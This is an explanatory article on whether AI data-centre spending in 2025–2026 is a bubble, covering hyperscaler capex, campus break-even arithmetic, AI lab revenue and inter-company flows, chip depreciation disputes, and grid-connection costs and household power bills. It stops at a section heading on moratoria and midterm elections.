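# Is AI data-centre spending a bubble, and what would a downturn expose?

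## What is being built, who pays, and what "bubble" means

Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, a handful of American technology companies have spent heavily on data centres, the buildings full of computers that run artificial intelligence. By the autumn of 2026, four of them were spending more than $200 billion a quarter. Critics call this a bubble, while defenders say customers want more computing than anyone can yet supply. Economists also worry that the construction may be making the US economy look stronger than it is.

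### One campus

In *Financing the AI Buildout* (2026), Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh worked out the cost of a representative site, a campus for training AI models that draws 200 megawatts (MW) of power. Over a year, that is about as much electricity as 170,000 average American households use. Cooling and other overheads take roughly a sixth of the power. The rest feeds some 1,170 racks, tall cabinets that each hold 72 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing. The campus holds around 84,000 GPUs in total. Each rack consumes about 142 kilowatts, compared with 5 to 10 for a rack in an older data centre, which is why companies mostly build new sites and use the old ones for other work.

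The campus costs about $8.2 billion. An earlier draft, which Van Nieuwerburgh circulated in March, shows the arithmetic:

- The building and its cooling and electrical systems cost about $11 million per MW, or $2.2 billion.
- Substations, transmission upgrades and the grid connection add about $0.4 billion.
- Computing equipment costs $5.6 billion, on the assumption that AI hardware fills 70 percent of the capacity at $40 million per MW.

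Computing equipment accounts for two-thirds of the spending, and building and power for one-third. In *Data Centers*, the slides for a March talk, Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) puts GPU servers at about 70 percent of the computing share and the network that connects them at another 15 percent.

The split matters because some parts last much longer than others. Alphabet, Google's parent company, told investors in October 2026 that servers and networking equipment made up about 65 percent of its technical spending that quarter, close to Van Nieuwerburgh's ratio. It expects this equipment to last about six years and the data centres themselves seven to forty. Most of the spending therefore has to earn its return quickly, however long the buildings last.

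### Money spent, money promised, money forecast

Capital expenditure, or capex, is spending on assets meant to last more than a year. Five firms dominate capex on AI data centres: Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle. The industry calls them hyperscalers because they run computing on the largest scale. A chart from the fund manager Vanguard, *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*, shows hyperscaler capex of $97 billion in 2020, $131 billion in 2021, $159 billion in 2022 and $154 billion in 2023. It then rose to $241 billion in 2024 and $416 billion in 2025. The consensus forecast for 2026 is $777 billion, about five times the 2023 figure.

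The companies' own plans also support this. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) tracks what the four largest companies tell investors each quarter. The table compares their plans as of late October with what they spent the year before. The spending figures come from the April edition (Platformonomics, 2026).

| Company | Spent in 2025 ($ billion) | Plan for 2026 ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 134.7 | about 220 |
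| Alphabet | 91.5 | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | 118 | 170 |
| Meta | 72.2 | 135–145 |
| Four together | 416.4 | 720–740 |

By the end of September, the four companies had spent over $515 billion, more than in the whole of 2025. To meet their plans, they need to spend a little over $200 billion in the last quarter, about as much as in the third. Microsoft trimmed its plan by $5 billion in October, but it blamed outside suppliers for delivering capacity late.

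Oracle spent about $55.7 billion in its financial year ending in May 2026, according to The Star's *Oracle's AI spending blows past estimates, raising worries over growing debt* (2026). It expects to spend up to $95 billion the following year, with customers repaying as much as $25 billion of that.

Totals from different trackers rarely agree, partly because they count different things. Microsoft includes new finance leases (long rentals that accountants treat much like purchases) in its capex, while Alphabet and Oracle report only cash spending. In *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4's release*, the research organisation Epoch AI used legal filings to put all five firms' capex on the same basis, and found a total of nearly half a trillion dollars for 2025.

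None of these numbers measures AI spending exactly, because the companies do not publish the AI share. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, accounted for $51 billion of the company's $79 billion of capex in the third quarter, and the rest went to its other operations. Capex can also understate spending, because it excludes the cost of ordinary leases that hyperscalers sign on other companies' data centres.

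National statistics are a better starting point for comparing the boom with the size of the economy. In *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, the economist Jason Furman (2026) estimated in November that spending on data centres and the computers and communications equipment inside them is about 2.5 percent of US gross domestic product (GDP, the value of everything the country produces), or roughly $840 billion a year. This figure is close to the hyperscaler total mostly by coincidence. Furman's estimate covers spending in the United States, whoever is paying, and includes equipment that businesses would have bought without an AI boom, whereas the hyperscaler total also includes spending abroad.

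All of that is money already spent or due to be spent this year. Much larger figures also circulate, but they measure commitments to future spending. The five hyperscalers have committed more than $3 trillion, according to a Bloomberg count that *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported at the end of October. About $1.3 trillion of it is rent on leases that have yet to start, some of which run for 30 years. The other $1.9 trillion is orders for things such as equipment and energy, including a few unrelated to data centres, such as content deals at Alphabet and Amazon. Alphabet alone accounts for over $1 trillion of the total and Meta for over $800 billion. A commitment becomes capex or rent only in the year it is billed, so adding it to the annual totals counts the same dollars twice.

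Forecasts are even less certain. Van Nieuwerburgh's projection of $10.3 trillion of investment between 2025 and 2032 includes many data-centre campuses where work has not started.

### Who does what

Several kinds of company stand between a person using a chatbot and the power station that supplies its electricity.

- Chip makers design the processors. Nvidia is by far the most important, and took $75.2 billion from data-centre customers in a single quarter of 2026, a figure that Wang and Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, cite as evidence that the boom is more than fantasy.
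- Hyperscalers buy most of the chips, use some themselves and rent out the rest. Epoch AI calculates that the five owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024.
- Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave, Lambda and Nebius, are younger companies whose main business is renting out AI chips, usually with a lot of borrowed money.
- AI labs make the models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceX's xAI dominate in the United States, as the Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, describe. They need computing for research, for training new models and for inference, which means running a finished model for its users.
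- Developers and landlords, among them Digital Realty, Equinix and Blackstone's QTS, put up data centres and lease them out.
- Lenders include banks, bond investors and private credit funds, which are investment funds that make loans.
- Utilities provide the electricity and the connection to the grid.

The roles overlap. Alphabet, for example, designs chips, runs a cloud business and owns an AI lab. The companies also depend on one another, the labs most of all. When Anthropic announced plans in November 2025 to invest $50 billion in American computing, its revenue was running below $9 billion a year, as Epoch AI notes. Such labs have mostly obtained their computing through hyperscalers, whose good credit reassures landlords and lenders. OpenAI has promised large payments to Oracle, which has in turn promised to buy large numbers of Nvidia's chips. If people and businesses pay less for AI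 than expected, less money reaches the labs, their cloud providers and the chipmakers.

### Two kinds of bubble

In everyday speech a bubble is any price that has gone up a lot. Economists mean something narrower, and Wang and Chen set it out in one line:

P = F + B

An asset's fundamental value is the cash it will pay its owner in future, discounted for delay and risk. A bubble is the part of the price above that value. This part brings in no income, so the only reason to pay for it is the hope of selling to someone else for more. In the simplest version of the theory, the bubble must grow every year at the rate of return investors demand, for as long as it lasts. A buyer who understands this may still buy if a later resale seems likely.

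People use "AI bubble" to mean two things. One is a valuation bubble, in which asset prices are well above what the assets' likely future income can justify. The other is an investment bubble, in which companies build more physical capacity than later demand can pay for, whatever happens to share prices.

An invented example shows how a company's shares can be overpriced even when its investment is sound. A company with no debt spends $100 million on a data centre that will run for five years and then be worth nothing. Investors want a return of 10 percent a year. If customers pay enough to leave $30 million a year after running costs, that income is worth about $114 million today, and the company was right to build. Now suppose excited investors bid the total value of its shares up to $300 million, creating a valuation bubble. When the bubble bursts, whoever bought at the top loses more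 than half their money, but the data centre stays in use and still earns more than it cost.

If demand disappoints and the centre nets only $15 million a year, its income is worth about $57 million. The centre cost $100 million, so the company should not have built it. If investors saw this coming and valued the shares at $57 million all along, there was overbuilding but no valuation bubble. Managers might knowingly overbuild if they feared falling behind a rival more than they feared wasting money.

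Valuation bubbles and investment bubbles tend to reinforce each other, since high share prices make it easy to raise money for construction. But identifying a valuation bubble requires evidence about prices and expected profits, while identifying an investment bubble requires evidence about capacity and paying customers. The fall in AI shares in late 2026 does not establish whether there was a bubble of either kind, because bad news lowers F as well as B. Nobody can observe F directly, so anyone who calls a share overpriced relies on their own forecast of its profits, and the error may be in that forecast rather than in the price.

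### Why a useful technology can still be a bubble

AI is plainly useful, but that doesn't rule out a bubble, although some of its defenders argue as if it did. Carollo and colleagues think AI has all the marks of a general-purpose technology, the kind of invention that raises productivity for many years, because it spreads widely, sets off further inventions and keeps improving. The internet also proved useful, with search and online shopping becoming central to the economy, yet Wang and Chen point out that many internet companies of the late 1990s were dramatically overvalued relative to the cash they eventually earned.

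This can happen if the benefit goes to somebody else. If several labs offer similar models and undercut each other, users get cheap AI and investors get thin profits. Investors can also lose money if demand arrives too late, for example if chips last six years but the customers take ten to appear. And even a company that does everything its admirers hoped for is a poor investment if its price assumed more. So the evidence that AI works, though there is now a great deal of it, raises the likely value of F without showing that P is below it.

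Huge spending and steep share prices do not on their own prove that investors are being foolish, because a real technological revolution would also produce them.

### The positions in the argument

The harshest view is that most of the spending is waste because the revenue will never come. The research firm Gartner has given a milder warning that much of the spending may never pay off.

The companies counter that demand justifies what they are building. Amazon told investors in October that AWS could grow by more than 40 percent in both 2027 and 2028, and called the moment "a once in a lifetime opportunity". Data-centre developers add that vacancy is at a record low and that strong tenants sign long leases in advance, so nobody is building on speculation. This argument is stronger for landlords than for the industry as a whole, because a signed lease shows that a hyperscaler expects demand,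 and the hyperscaler could be wrong.

Others concede that the companies are building too much but expect new owners to buy the surplus cheaply and use it later. The campus budget gives some reason for caution, because the $5.6 billion of computing gear will be old within a few years and only the $2.6 billion of building and power equipment is long-lived.

The last view, which is about the economy more than about AI, is that the boom makes the United States economy look stronger than it is. Van Nieuwerburgh told Columbia Business School, "We’d basically be in a recession right now without data centers." Furman used the Federal Reserve's model of the economy and found a much smaller effect. Someone can believe that the boom is masking weakness elsewhere and still expect every data centre to pay for itself.

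## Whether AI revenue can repay the spending

Judging whether data-centre spending is a bubble requires comparing the income data centres need with the income they are likely to get. The income they need can be worked out from their cost and a few assumptions, but the income they will get is far less certain, partly because AI companies report revenue differently and partly because much of it is money they pay one another.

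### What one campus must earn

Suppose a company buys equipment for K dollars. The equipment lasts n years and is then worthless, and the company wants a return of r a year. A dollar that arrives in a year's time is worth only 1/(1 + r) today, because the company could have invested the money elsewhere at r. A dollar two years away is worth 1/(1 + r)², and so on. If the equipment brings in the same income A every year, the company breaks even when those payments, discounted like this, add up to what it spent:

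K = A/(1 + r) + A/(1 + r)² + … + A/(1 + r)^n

Adding up the series and solving for A gives the yearly capital cost:

A = K × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

Banks use the same formula to set the payments on a fixed-rate mortgage. Each payment covers a return on the money still tied up and repays some of the original sum.

Chips and buildings wear out at such different speeds that they need separate calculations. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that a campus drawing 1 gigawatt (GW), five times the size of the 200 MW example, costs about $41 billion. With computing equipment at two-thirds of that, the chips and everything attached to them cost $27.3 billion, and the buildings and power equipment cost $13.7 billion. Take a required return of 10 percent, chips that last five years and buildings that last 20:

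- Computing equipment needs $27.3 billion × 0.264, or $7.2 billion a year.
- Buildings and power need $13.7 billion × 0.117, or $1.6 billion a year.

So the campus must bring in about $8.8 billion a year before it pays for electricity or staff. A little over $6 billion of this repays the original investment, and the rest is the 10 percent return. Running a full gigawatt all year adds only about $0.6 billion for electricity, at an assumed price of 7 cents per kilowatt-hour.

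Cloud companies often bill AI computing by the GPU-hour, the use of one chip for one hour (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*). A 1 GW campus holds about 420,000 GPUs, which provide 3.7 billion GPU-hours a year if customers rent every chip around the clock. The campus would then need to earn $2.39 per GPU-hour. In the table below, each row after the first changes one assumption. The last column multiplies the result by 183 GW, the capacity that Van Nieuwerburgh expects developers to complete in the United States by 2032.

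| Assumption | 1 GW campus ($ billion a year) | Price per GPU-hour | 183 GW ($ trillion a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-year chips, 20-year buildings, 10 percent return | 8.8 | $2.39 | 1.6 |
| Chips last three years | 12.6 | $3.41 | 2.3 |
| Chips last six years | 7.9 | $2.14 | 1.4 |
| Return of 5 percent | 7.4 | $2.01 | 1.4 |
| Return of 15 percent | 10.3 | $2.80 | 1.9 |
| Buildings last 30 years | 8.7 | $2.35 | 1.6 |

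The cost depends most on how long the chips last. If they last three years instead of five, it rises by more than 40 percent, whereas ten extra years of building life save almost nothing. Idle time can add as much as early retirement. If customers rent the chips for only 70 percent of the hours, the price has to rise to $3.41, the same as for three-year chips that are never idle.

### Scaling up to the country

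The national figure of $1.6 trillion a year is nearly 5 percent of current US GDP, although customers abroad would pay some of it. It is a long extrapolation that assumes developers build all 183 GW and every campus costs what a new one costs today. If developers build only half of that capacity, the figure halves.

A nearer-term test is whether AI revenue can repay the hyperscalers' capex for 2025 and 2026, which they have mostly spent already. That capex comes to about $1.2 trillion, including the forecast for the rest of this year. If the split between computing and buildings is the same as in the campus budget, it needs to bring in about $257 billion a year while the chips last. The capex total includes some spending unrelated to AI and leaves out the neoclouds and leased data centres. The required income will keep rising if companies carry out their plans. Wang and Chen cite a Goldman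 Sachs model in which yearly AI capex grows from about $765 billion in 2026 to $1.6 trillion in 2031.

### What customers pay now

OpenAI ended November with annualised revenue of roughly $50 billion. That was about the same as two months earlier and 20 percent below its internal target, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Forlini (2026) describes in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*.

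Annualised revenue, or run rate, scales sales over a short period up to a full year, so it can differ greatly from the revenue a company books. 董's *万亿估值背后的“数字口径游戏”* relays an October Bloomberg report that OpenAI expected revenue of only about $35 billion for 2026. According to the same report, Anthropic booked about $4.6 billion in 2025, a year in which it announced a run rate above $9 billion. This doesn't necessarily mean either company did anything wrong, because when sales are growing quickly, the latest month is always far above the average of the past twelve.

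Anthropic sold shares to the public in November, so its figures are now the more detailed. Its revenue was $16.956 billion in the third quarter, up from $11.555 billion in the second and $1.382 billion a year earlier, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Its run rate at the end of October was $81 billion. Anthropic calculates this by multiplying the last 28 days of usage fees by 13 and adding a month of subscription fees multiplied by 12, according to *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (Ehsan, 2026). Multiplying third-quarter revenue by four gives about $68 billion. Part of the difference is growth since the summer, but one unusually busy month would also raise the run rate.

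The two labs also count sales through partners differently. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, gives the example of a customer who pays $100 for an AI service through a cloud provider. Anthropic can record the full $100 as revenue and list the provider's cut as an expense, which is gross reporting. OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales, which is net reporting. Both methods are legitimate, and the choice depends on who controls the customer relationship and who is responsible for delivering the product. The difference explains why many outlets, including Axios, reported in September that OpenAI had a run rate of $70 billion. People had raised the figure to match Anthropic's method because investors wanted a fair comparison.

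On the gross basis, customers are paying the two labs roughly $150 billion a year. This is a little under 60 percent of the $257 billion in revenue that two years of hyperscaler spending requires, and the labs also have to pay researchers from it. The rest has to come from other labs, advertising, the hyperscalers' own AI products and ordinary cloud computing.

Amazon, Microsoft and Google may well earn back their spending on AI data centres, because their cloud businesses are large and growing fast. The table shows their third-quarter results, which Haranas (2026) compares in *AWS Vs. Microsoft Azure Vs. Google Cloud Q3 Earnings Face-Off*.

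| Cloud business | Revenue, Q3 2026 ($ billion) | A year earlier ($ billion) | Growth | Operating income ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon (AWS) | 46.0 | 33.0 | 39% | 17.8 |
| Microsoft Azure | 33.2 | 22.4 | 48% | not published |
| Google Cloud | 30.7 | 15.2 | 103% | 11.1 |

The companies don't publish how much of this revenue comes from AI, and Carpinelli and colleagues thought in January that conventional services probably still made up most of it. The increase in revenue is a better guide to AI's contribution than the total. Together the three businesses took in $39 billion more in the quarter than a year earlier, or about $157 billion more at an annual rate. Their parent companies spent $344 billion on capex in 2025, which needs to bring in about $74 billion a year on the campus assumptions. So last year's spending looks as if it is paying for itself, with money left over for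 electricity and staff. But some of the growth came from ordinary cloud services, and some from equipment installed in 2026 that needs a return of its own. More of it came from AI labs that are spending their investors' money.

### Money that passes from lab to cloud

If a business pays an AI lab $100 and the lab spends $70 of it on rented computing, the lab and its cloud provider report $170 of revenue between them, but only $100 came from outside. Adding the labs' sales to the cloud providers' sales therefore counts some of the money twice, and the sums involved are large.

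OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion of revenue in the September quarter, about 11 percent of Microsoft's total, as Bishop (2026) reported in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*. In the financial year that ended in June, OpenAI brought in $24.1 billion, including revenue-sharing payments, according to Prior (2026) in *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI*. Corden (2026), in *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI*, puts OpenAI's share of Microsoft's AI revenue at about 70 percent.

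OpenAI's annual revenue run rate of $50 billion works out at $12.5 billion a quarter. It paid the equivalent of four-fifths of that to Microsoft alone, and it also has to pay other suppliers and thousands of staff. Investors cover the gap between its revenue and its costs. Microsoft's AI revenue therefore depends on investors' willingness to finance OpenAI as well as on what customers will pay to use OpenAI's models.

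Anthropic also rents computing from two of its own shareholders, Amazon and Alphabet. Ehsan points out that part of their investment returns to them as payments for computing, an arrangement known as vendor financing. That makes it hard to judge how much computing Anthropic would buy without their money. But Anthropic's customers cover nearly all of its costs. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that it spent $17.5 billion in that quarter against revenue of $17.0 billion. Of that spending, $2 billion was a non-cash charge for matching employees' donations. Most of what Anthropic pays the two companies therefore comes from customers outside the industry who chose to spend money on AI.

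Even totals for the cloud market may now count some dollars twice. Synergy Research Group, which measured the market at $168 billion in the third quarter, has ranked Anthropic among the ten largest providers for the first time (Haranas, 2026, *Cloud Market Share Q3*). Anthropic is also one of the largest customers of the companies ranked above it.

### How long a chip lasts

The break-even price and the profit that companies report today both depend heavily on the life of the chips. Accountants spread the cost of a machine over its expected life as a yearly charge called depreciation. Rajgopal (2026), in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, gives the example of a $40,000 chip. Depreciated over four years, it adds $10,000 a year to expenses. Assuming eight years instead cuts the charge to $5,000 and raises reported profit by $5,000 a year, though no cash has moved. On the 1 GW campus, assuming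 six years rather than three cuts the yearly charge for computing equipment from $9.1 billion to $4.6 billion.

Hyperscalers have lengthened the assumed lives of their servers and network equipment since 2020, and only Amazon has shortened them, in 2025, according to Elder in *Big tech’s $680bn buy-now-book-later problem*. Longer assumed lives raise reported earnings by spreading depreciation over more years. Alphabet raised its earnings guidance by $3 billion in 2023 after adding a year or two to the life of its data-centre equipment.

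Michael Burry, the investor whose bet against American mortgages became the subject of *The Big Short*, calls understating depreciation "one of the most common frauds of the modern era". He estimates that the largest technology companies will understate it by about $176 billion between 2026 and 2028, or some $59 billion a year. Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet together made about $115 billion of operating income in the third quarter, an annual rate of about $460 billion. If Burry is right, the overstatement would equal at most about an eighth of the three companies' operating profit, and less in practice because his estimate also covers Meta and Oracle. That would be serious for anyone valuing the shares, but it would not make the companies unprofitable.

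The physical evidence is against him. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) lists when cloud companies retired earlier Nvidia chips. Google retired the P100 nine years after its launch, Microsoft retired the V100 after eight, and both retired the K80 after about seven. None of these chips were retired because they had stopped working.

Zeoli also corrects a widely quoted chip failure rate of 9 percent a year. It comes from a Meta training run on 16,384 H100 chips, which had 419 unplanned stoppages in 54 days. Most memory errors that stop a run clear up after a restart, so a stoppage does not necessarily mean that a chip has died. On the Delta supercomputer, which holds 448 A100s and 608 H100s, technicians replaced only six cards over the periods studied, an annual rate of 0.36 percent for the A100s and 0.82 percent for the H100s.

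Defenders of the accounting also point to the rental market. Duprey (2026), in *Michael Burry Warned AI Chips Would Lose Value Fast*, argues that rental prices for older chips are hard to reconcile with Burry's prediction. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, says better software keeps old hardware productive for longer. CoreWeave's lenders seem to agree, since they accept a six-year life for its GPUs, according to Cape Fear Advisors (2026) in *The Second Contract*.

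None of this settles what a chip will earn in its fifth or sixth year. Rajgopal objects that an old chip still running doesn't prove that the accounting is right or that the investment earns enough. According to Cape Fear Advisors, when a chip's first rental contract ends, the owner will accept almost any price above the cost of running it, because the alternative is to leave the chip idle. The customer will pay no more than it would cost to produce the same computing itself. The price between those limits depends on how scarce computing is. It is very scarce at the moment, so current rents on old chips are weak evidence of what they would fetch in a glut.

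Zeoli thinks the real problem is that a chip earns most of its money early, which the argument over six-year depreciation misses. Suppose the equipment on the 1 GW campus earns 20 percent less each year. To repay its cost over five years at a 10 percent return, it has to bring in $10.3 billion in the first year and $4.2 billion in the fifth. Six-year depreciation is $4.6 billion every year, so the campus looks very profitable when it is new but makes an accounting loss by year five, even before electricity costs. The hyperscalers bought most of their chips recently, so those chips are still in their profitable years, and their margins would look good even if six years were exactly the right depreciation period.

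Cooper (2026), in *Hyperscaler depreciation*, also finds the assumed lives reasonable and sees the problem in the accounting rules. Under American rules, a company that changes its estimate doesn't correct earlier years but spreads the chip's remaining book value over its new remaining life. Rajgopal's $40,000 chip, on a six-year schedule, would still have $20,000 on the books after three years. If the company then decided that the chip would last only one more year, it would charge all $20,000 in that year, three times the usual amount. A mistake about chip lives would therefore stay hidden for years and then reduce profits all at once, probably when business was already bad.

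### Whether demand can grow fast enough

Other businesses use the same data centres, so the labs' revenue doesn't have to support the whole 183 GW. If it did, it would need to grow more than tenfold from about $150 billion by 2032, or by roughly 49 percent a year. Growth of 25 percent a year, which would be very fast in most industries, would take revenue to about $570 billion and support only 65 GW.

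Recent growth has been faster than that. The three large clouds grew by 56 percent in the year to the third quarter, and their growth has sped up for three quarters running, according to 中财网's *北美云厂商AI算力供不应求 业绩高能见度支撑估值* (2026), a Chinese market report. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose twelvefold in a year. Its quarterly growth slowed from 144 percent in the second quarter to 47 percent in the third, but 47 percent in three months hardly suggests a saturated market. More than 11,900 customers now pay Anthropic at least $100,000 a year, compared with just over 950 a year earlier. Existing customers have increased their spending about ninefold.

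The best evidence that companies have not yet overbuilt is the high price of short-term computing. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are all short of capacity, according to *AWS vs Azure vs Google Cloud* (Sean, 2026). Anthropic spent $5 billion in the third quarter on short-term computing that, by its own account, cost significantly more than it would have under a multi-year contract. In a glut, owners of idle machines would rent them out cheaply. Carpinelli and colleagues also found high utilisation in January and calculated that a new AI data centre, at the prices of the time, would earn back its cost quickly. The fibre-optic cable that lay unused after the dot-com boom is therefore a poor comparison for the data centres open today, though it may prove a better one for those due to open in 2029.

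How reassuring the cloud companies' order books are also depends on who placed the orders. AWS and Google Cloud have more than $1.1 trillion of undelivered orders, some for as late as 2029, according to 中财网. Anthropic alone has committed to spend about $121 billion with Google Cloud. Its purchase and lease commitments total $900.9 billion, of which $451.6 billion is due by the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). The amount due by 2030 averages more than $100 billion a year, which exceeds Anthropic's annual run rate of $81 billion. Such commitments are good evidence of what Anthropic expects to sell, but they give lenders much less evidence of whether its customers will buy it.

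Better models should bring in more customers, and models are improving quickly. Carollo and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms make models three times more efficient each year. But if a task needs a third of the computing it needed last year, customers must run three times as many tasks to keep the same chips busy. So far they have run even more than that, because cheaper and more capable models make it worthwhile to automate more kinds of work. Carollo and colleagues also find that adoption is rising fast, yet most firms use AI lightly or not at all. This could mean that demand has room to grow, or that many firms have tried AI and found little use for it. The paper's survey evidence, mostly from the first half of 2026, is consistent with both.

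OpenAI's flat autumn revenue is the most obvious bad news. Forlini links it to the poor reception of its GPT-6.2 model and stronger competition, including from Google's Neon model. Anthropic, meanwhile, added about $10 billion to its run rate in October alone. Customers who switch labs still need computing, so this looks more like one company losing ground than a fall in demand for AI. But companies that built specifically for OpenAI are still exposed. Oracle, to which OpenAI has promised large payments, fell to its lowest share price in more than three years on December 4, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026).

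Falling prices threaten the industry more broadly. Between the second and third quarters, price cuts on new models and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million, or 5 percent of its second-quarter total. Large customers can also build their own models. Microsoft has reportedly been replacing OpenAI's and Anthropic's models with its own to save money (Wheatley, 2026, *Microsoft is reportedly ditching OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models*).

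Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, could also cut into the labs' revenue. Many come from China, and Amazon released its first in December. Few Americans use them so far. Carollo and colleagues report that fewer than 6 percent of consumers who use AI chose an open model in March, and that the share of businesses paying for platforms associated with such models was also below 6 percent. But these models have gained a lot of ground on OpenRouter and Vercel, services that direct each request to a suitable model and attract heavy users who watch their costs. Other customers may follow. If they do, the hyperscalers would keep some of the business, because open models still have to run on somebody's chips, but the labs would lose their margins and with them the means to honour hundreds of billions of dollars in computing contracts.

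Some of today's demand also exists because investors are paying for it. *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) reports that OpenAI made an operating loss of $13.5 billion last quarter. Forlini reports that OpenAI expects to use $45 billion of cash this year and has about $130 billion on its balance sheet, enough for just under three years at that pace. Part of the loss comes from research and training the next model, so not all of it is a subsidy to users. But nobody can know how many of those users would stay until OpenAI charges enough to cover its costs.

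## Power plants, grid connections and local opposition

A data centre earns nothing until it has electricity, which usually arrives last. Developers can build a data centre in about two years, but a new high-voltage line or power station often takes much longer. Van Nieuwerburgh considers access to power, transmission capacity and suitable sites as important to AI's expansion as better models and chips. Wang and Chen cite an International Energy Agency (IEA) projection that the world's data centres will use 950 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, up from 485 in 2025.

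### From request to supply

A developer first tells the local utility how much power the site will need and when. Engineers then model the network to find out which lines and transformers the new load would overload. They estimate the cost of upgrades, and the developer signs an agreement and puts down money. The utility can then order equipment, obtain permits and build. Large transformers alone can take two or three years to arrive. If another developer drops out of the queue, the engineers may have to redo their studies for all the projects behind it.

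Waiting times for a grid connection vary widely by location. Dominion Energy, which supplies most of the data centres in Northern Virginia, warned in 2024 that large new sites could wait up to seven years. New power stations also have to queue. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that a typical plant completed in 2023 began operating nearly five years after requesting a connection, compared with less than two years in 2008.

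Many developers therefore plan to generate electricity on site. Gas turbines are the obvious choice, but they are scarce too. By the end of 2025 GE Vernova, one of the three main makers of large turbines, had sold nearly everything it could deliver through 2028. Fuel cells, which make electricity from gas through a chemical reaction instead of burning it, are quicker to get. Bloom Energy, the best-known supplier, said in 2025 that it could power an entire data centre for Oracle within 90 days. But fuel cells and turbines both need gas, so developers may still have to wait for a pipeline.

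### Who pays if the data centre never opens

Regulators let a utility recover the cost of approved equipment from its customers, along with a return for its investors. Leaving out taxes and running costs, the yearly charge is:

Charge = depreciation + allowed return × cost not yet recovered

Suppose a utility with 500,000 other customers spends $400 million on lines and substations for one campus. The equipment lasts 40 years, and the regulator allows a return of 7.5 percent. In the first year, depreciation is $10 million and the return is $30 million, for a total cost of $40 million. The table shows who pays it if nobody else needs the equipment.

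| What happens | Campus pays ($ million a year) | Each other customer pays ($ a year) |
|---|---|---|
| The campus opens and covers the full cost | 40 | 0 |
| The developer cancels and owes nothing | 0 | 80 |
| The developer cancels but must pay 80 percent | 32 | 16 |
| The campus closes after a 12-year contract | 0 | 62 |

In the last case, the utility still has $280 million to recover when the contract ends. The regulator could refuse to let it charge customers for this, leaving shareholders with the loss. But regulators usually ask whether the spending was prudent when the utility decided on it, and a utility with a signed customer can make a good case that it was. Utilities also earn their profit on what they build, which gives them a reason to believe optimistic forecasts.

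Special tariffs for large customers are meant to protect other customers. In July 2025 Ohio's regulator approved one of the stricter ones, for the utility AEP Ohio. New data centres above 25 MW must pay for at least 85 percent of the capacity they sign up for, even if they use less, for up to 12 years. They also have to show that they can afford it, and they owe a fee if they cancel. Utilities in many other states have since proposed or adopted similar terms.

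These tariffs don't remove the risk. A 12-year contract covers less than a third of the life of a 40-year asset, and a promise to pay is worth little if the company that signed it has no other assets. The tariffs also apply only to the customer's own utility, while many of the costs of a new data centre are spread across the whole region.

### How much of the demand is real

A connection request costs little compared with a campus, so developers often ask several utilities for the same supply and build wherever they can get it first. Each utility then counts the project in its forecast. At AEP Ohio, requests from data-centre developers fell from more than 30 GW to about 13 GW once a new tariff required them to commit money. The drop gives some idea of the overcounting, though some developers may have taken real projects to states with easier terms.

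Texas's grid operator, ERCOT, found that data centres were drawing only about half of the power they had requested, and in 2025 it began to reduce its forecasts to match. By the end of that year, large customers had asked ERCOT for more than 200 GW, over twice the Texas grid's record demand. Half of that would still be enough to double the state's peak demand.

Even a finished data centre rarely runs at its full rating, because operators keep spare capacity and fill their buildings gradually. The IEA puts global data-centre capacity at 97 GW in 2025, and consumption of 485 terawatt-hours equals an average draw of 55 GW, or 57 percent of that capacity. Utilities still have to plan for the busiest hour rather than average demand.

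Phantom requests, for data centres that will never be built, make grid-connection queues overstate how much AI construction and chip buying is to come. But they can also cause overbuilding in the power system, because a utility that relies on the queue may build lines and power stations for customers who never arrive.

### Household bills and capacity prices

The clearest effect on bills has come through PJM, which runs the grid for about 67 million people from New Jersey to Illinois. PJM uses auctions to pay power-station owners to have capacity available in a future year, and everyone who uses the grid shares the cost. The price was $28.92 per megawatt-day for the year from June 2024. It rose to $269.92 the next year and $329.17 the year after. An auction in December 2025, for the year from June 2027, reached its price cap of $333.44 and still left PJM 6.6 GW short of the capacity it wanted.

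PJM's independent market monitor calculated that existing and expected data centres added $9.3 billion to the cost of capacity for the year from June 2025, 63 percent of the total. That is nearly $140 for each person PJM serves, although businesses pay much of it directly. Some of those data centres had not opened yet. The auctions rely on forecasts, so households can pay for demand that never appears, even if no utility builds anything to meet it.

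Elsewhere the evidence is more mixed. Average household electricity prices rose by about 5 percent in 2025, but gas prices, storm damage and the replacement of old equipment also push up bills. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle found that, between 2019 and 2024, prices tended to rise less in states where demand grew faster. A large new customer can lower everyone else's bills by sharing the cost of the existing grid. If the campus in the example paid $50 million a year instead of $40 million, the other customers would each save $20. This works while the grid has spare capacity, but PJM's auctions suggest that its grid no longer does.

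### Moratoria and the midterm elections

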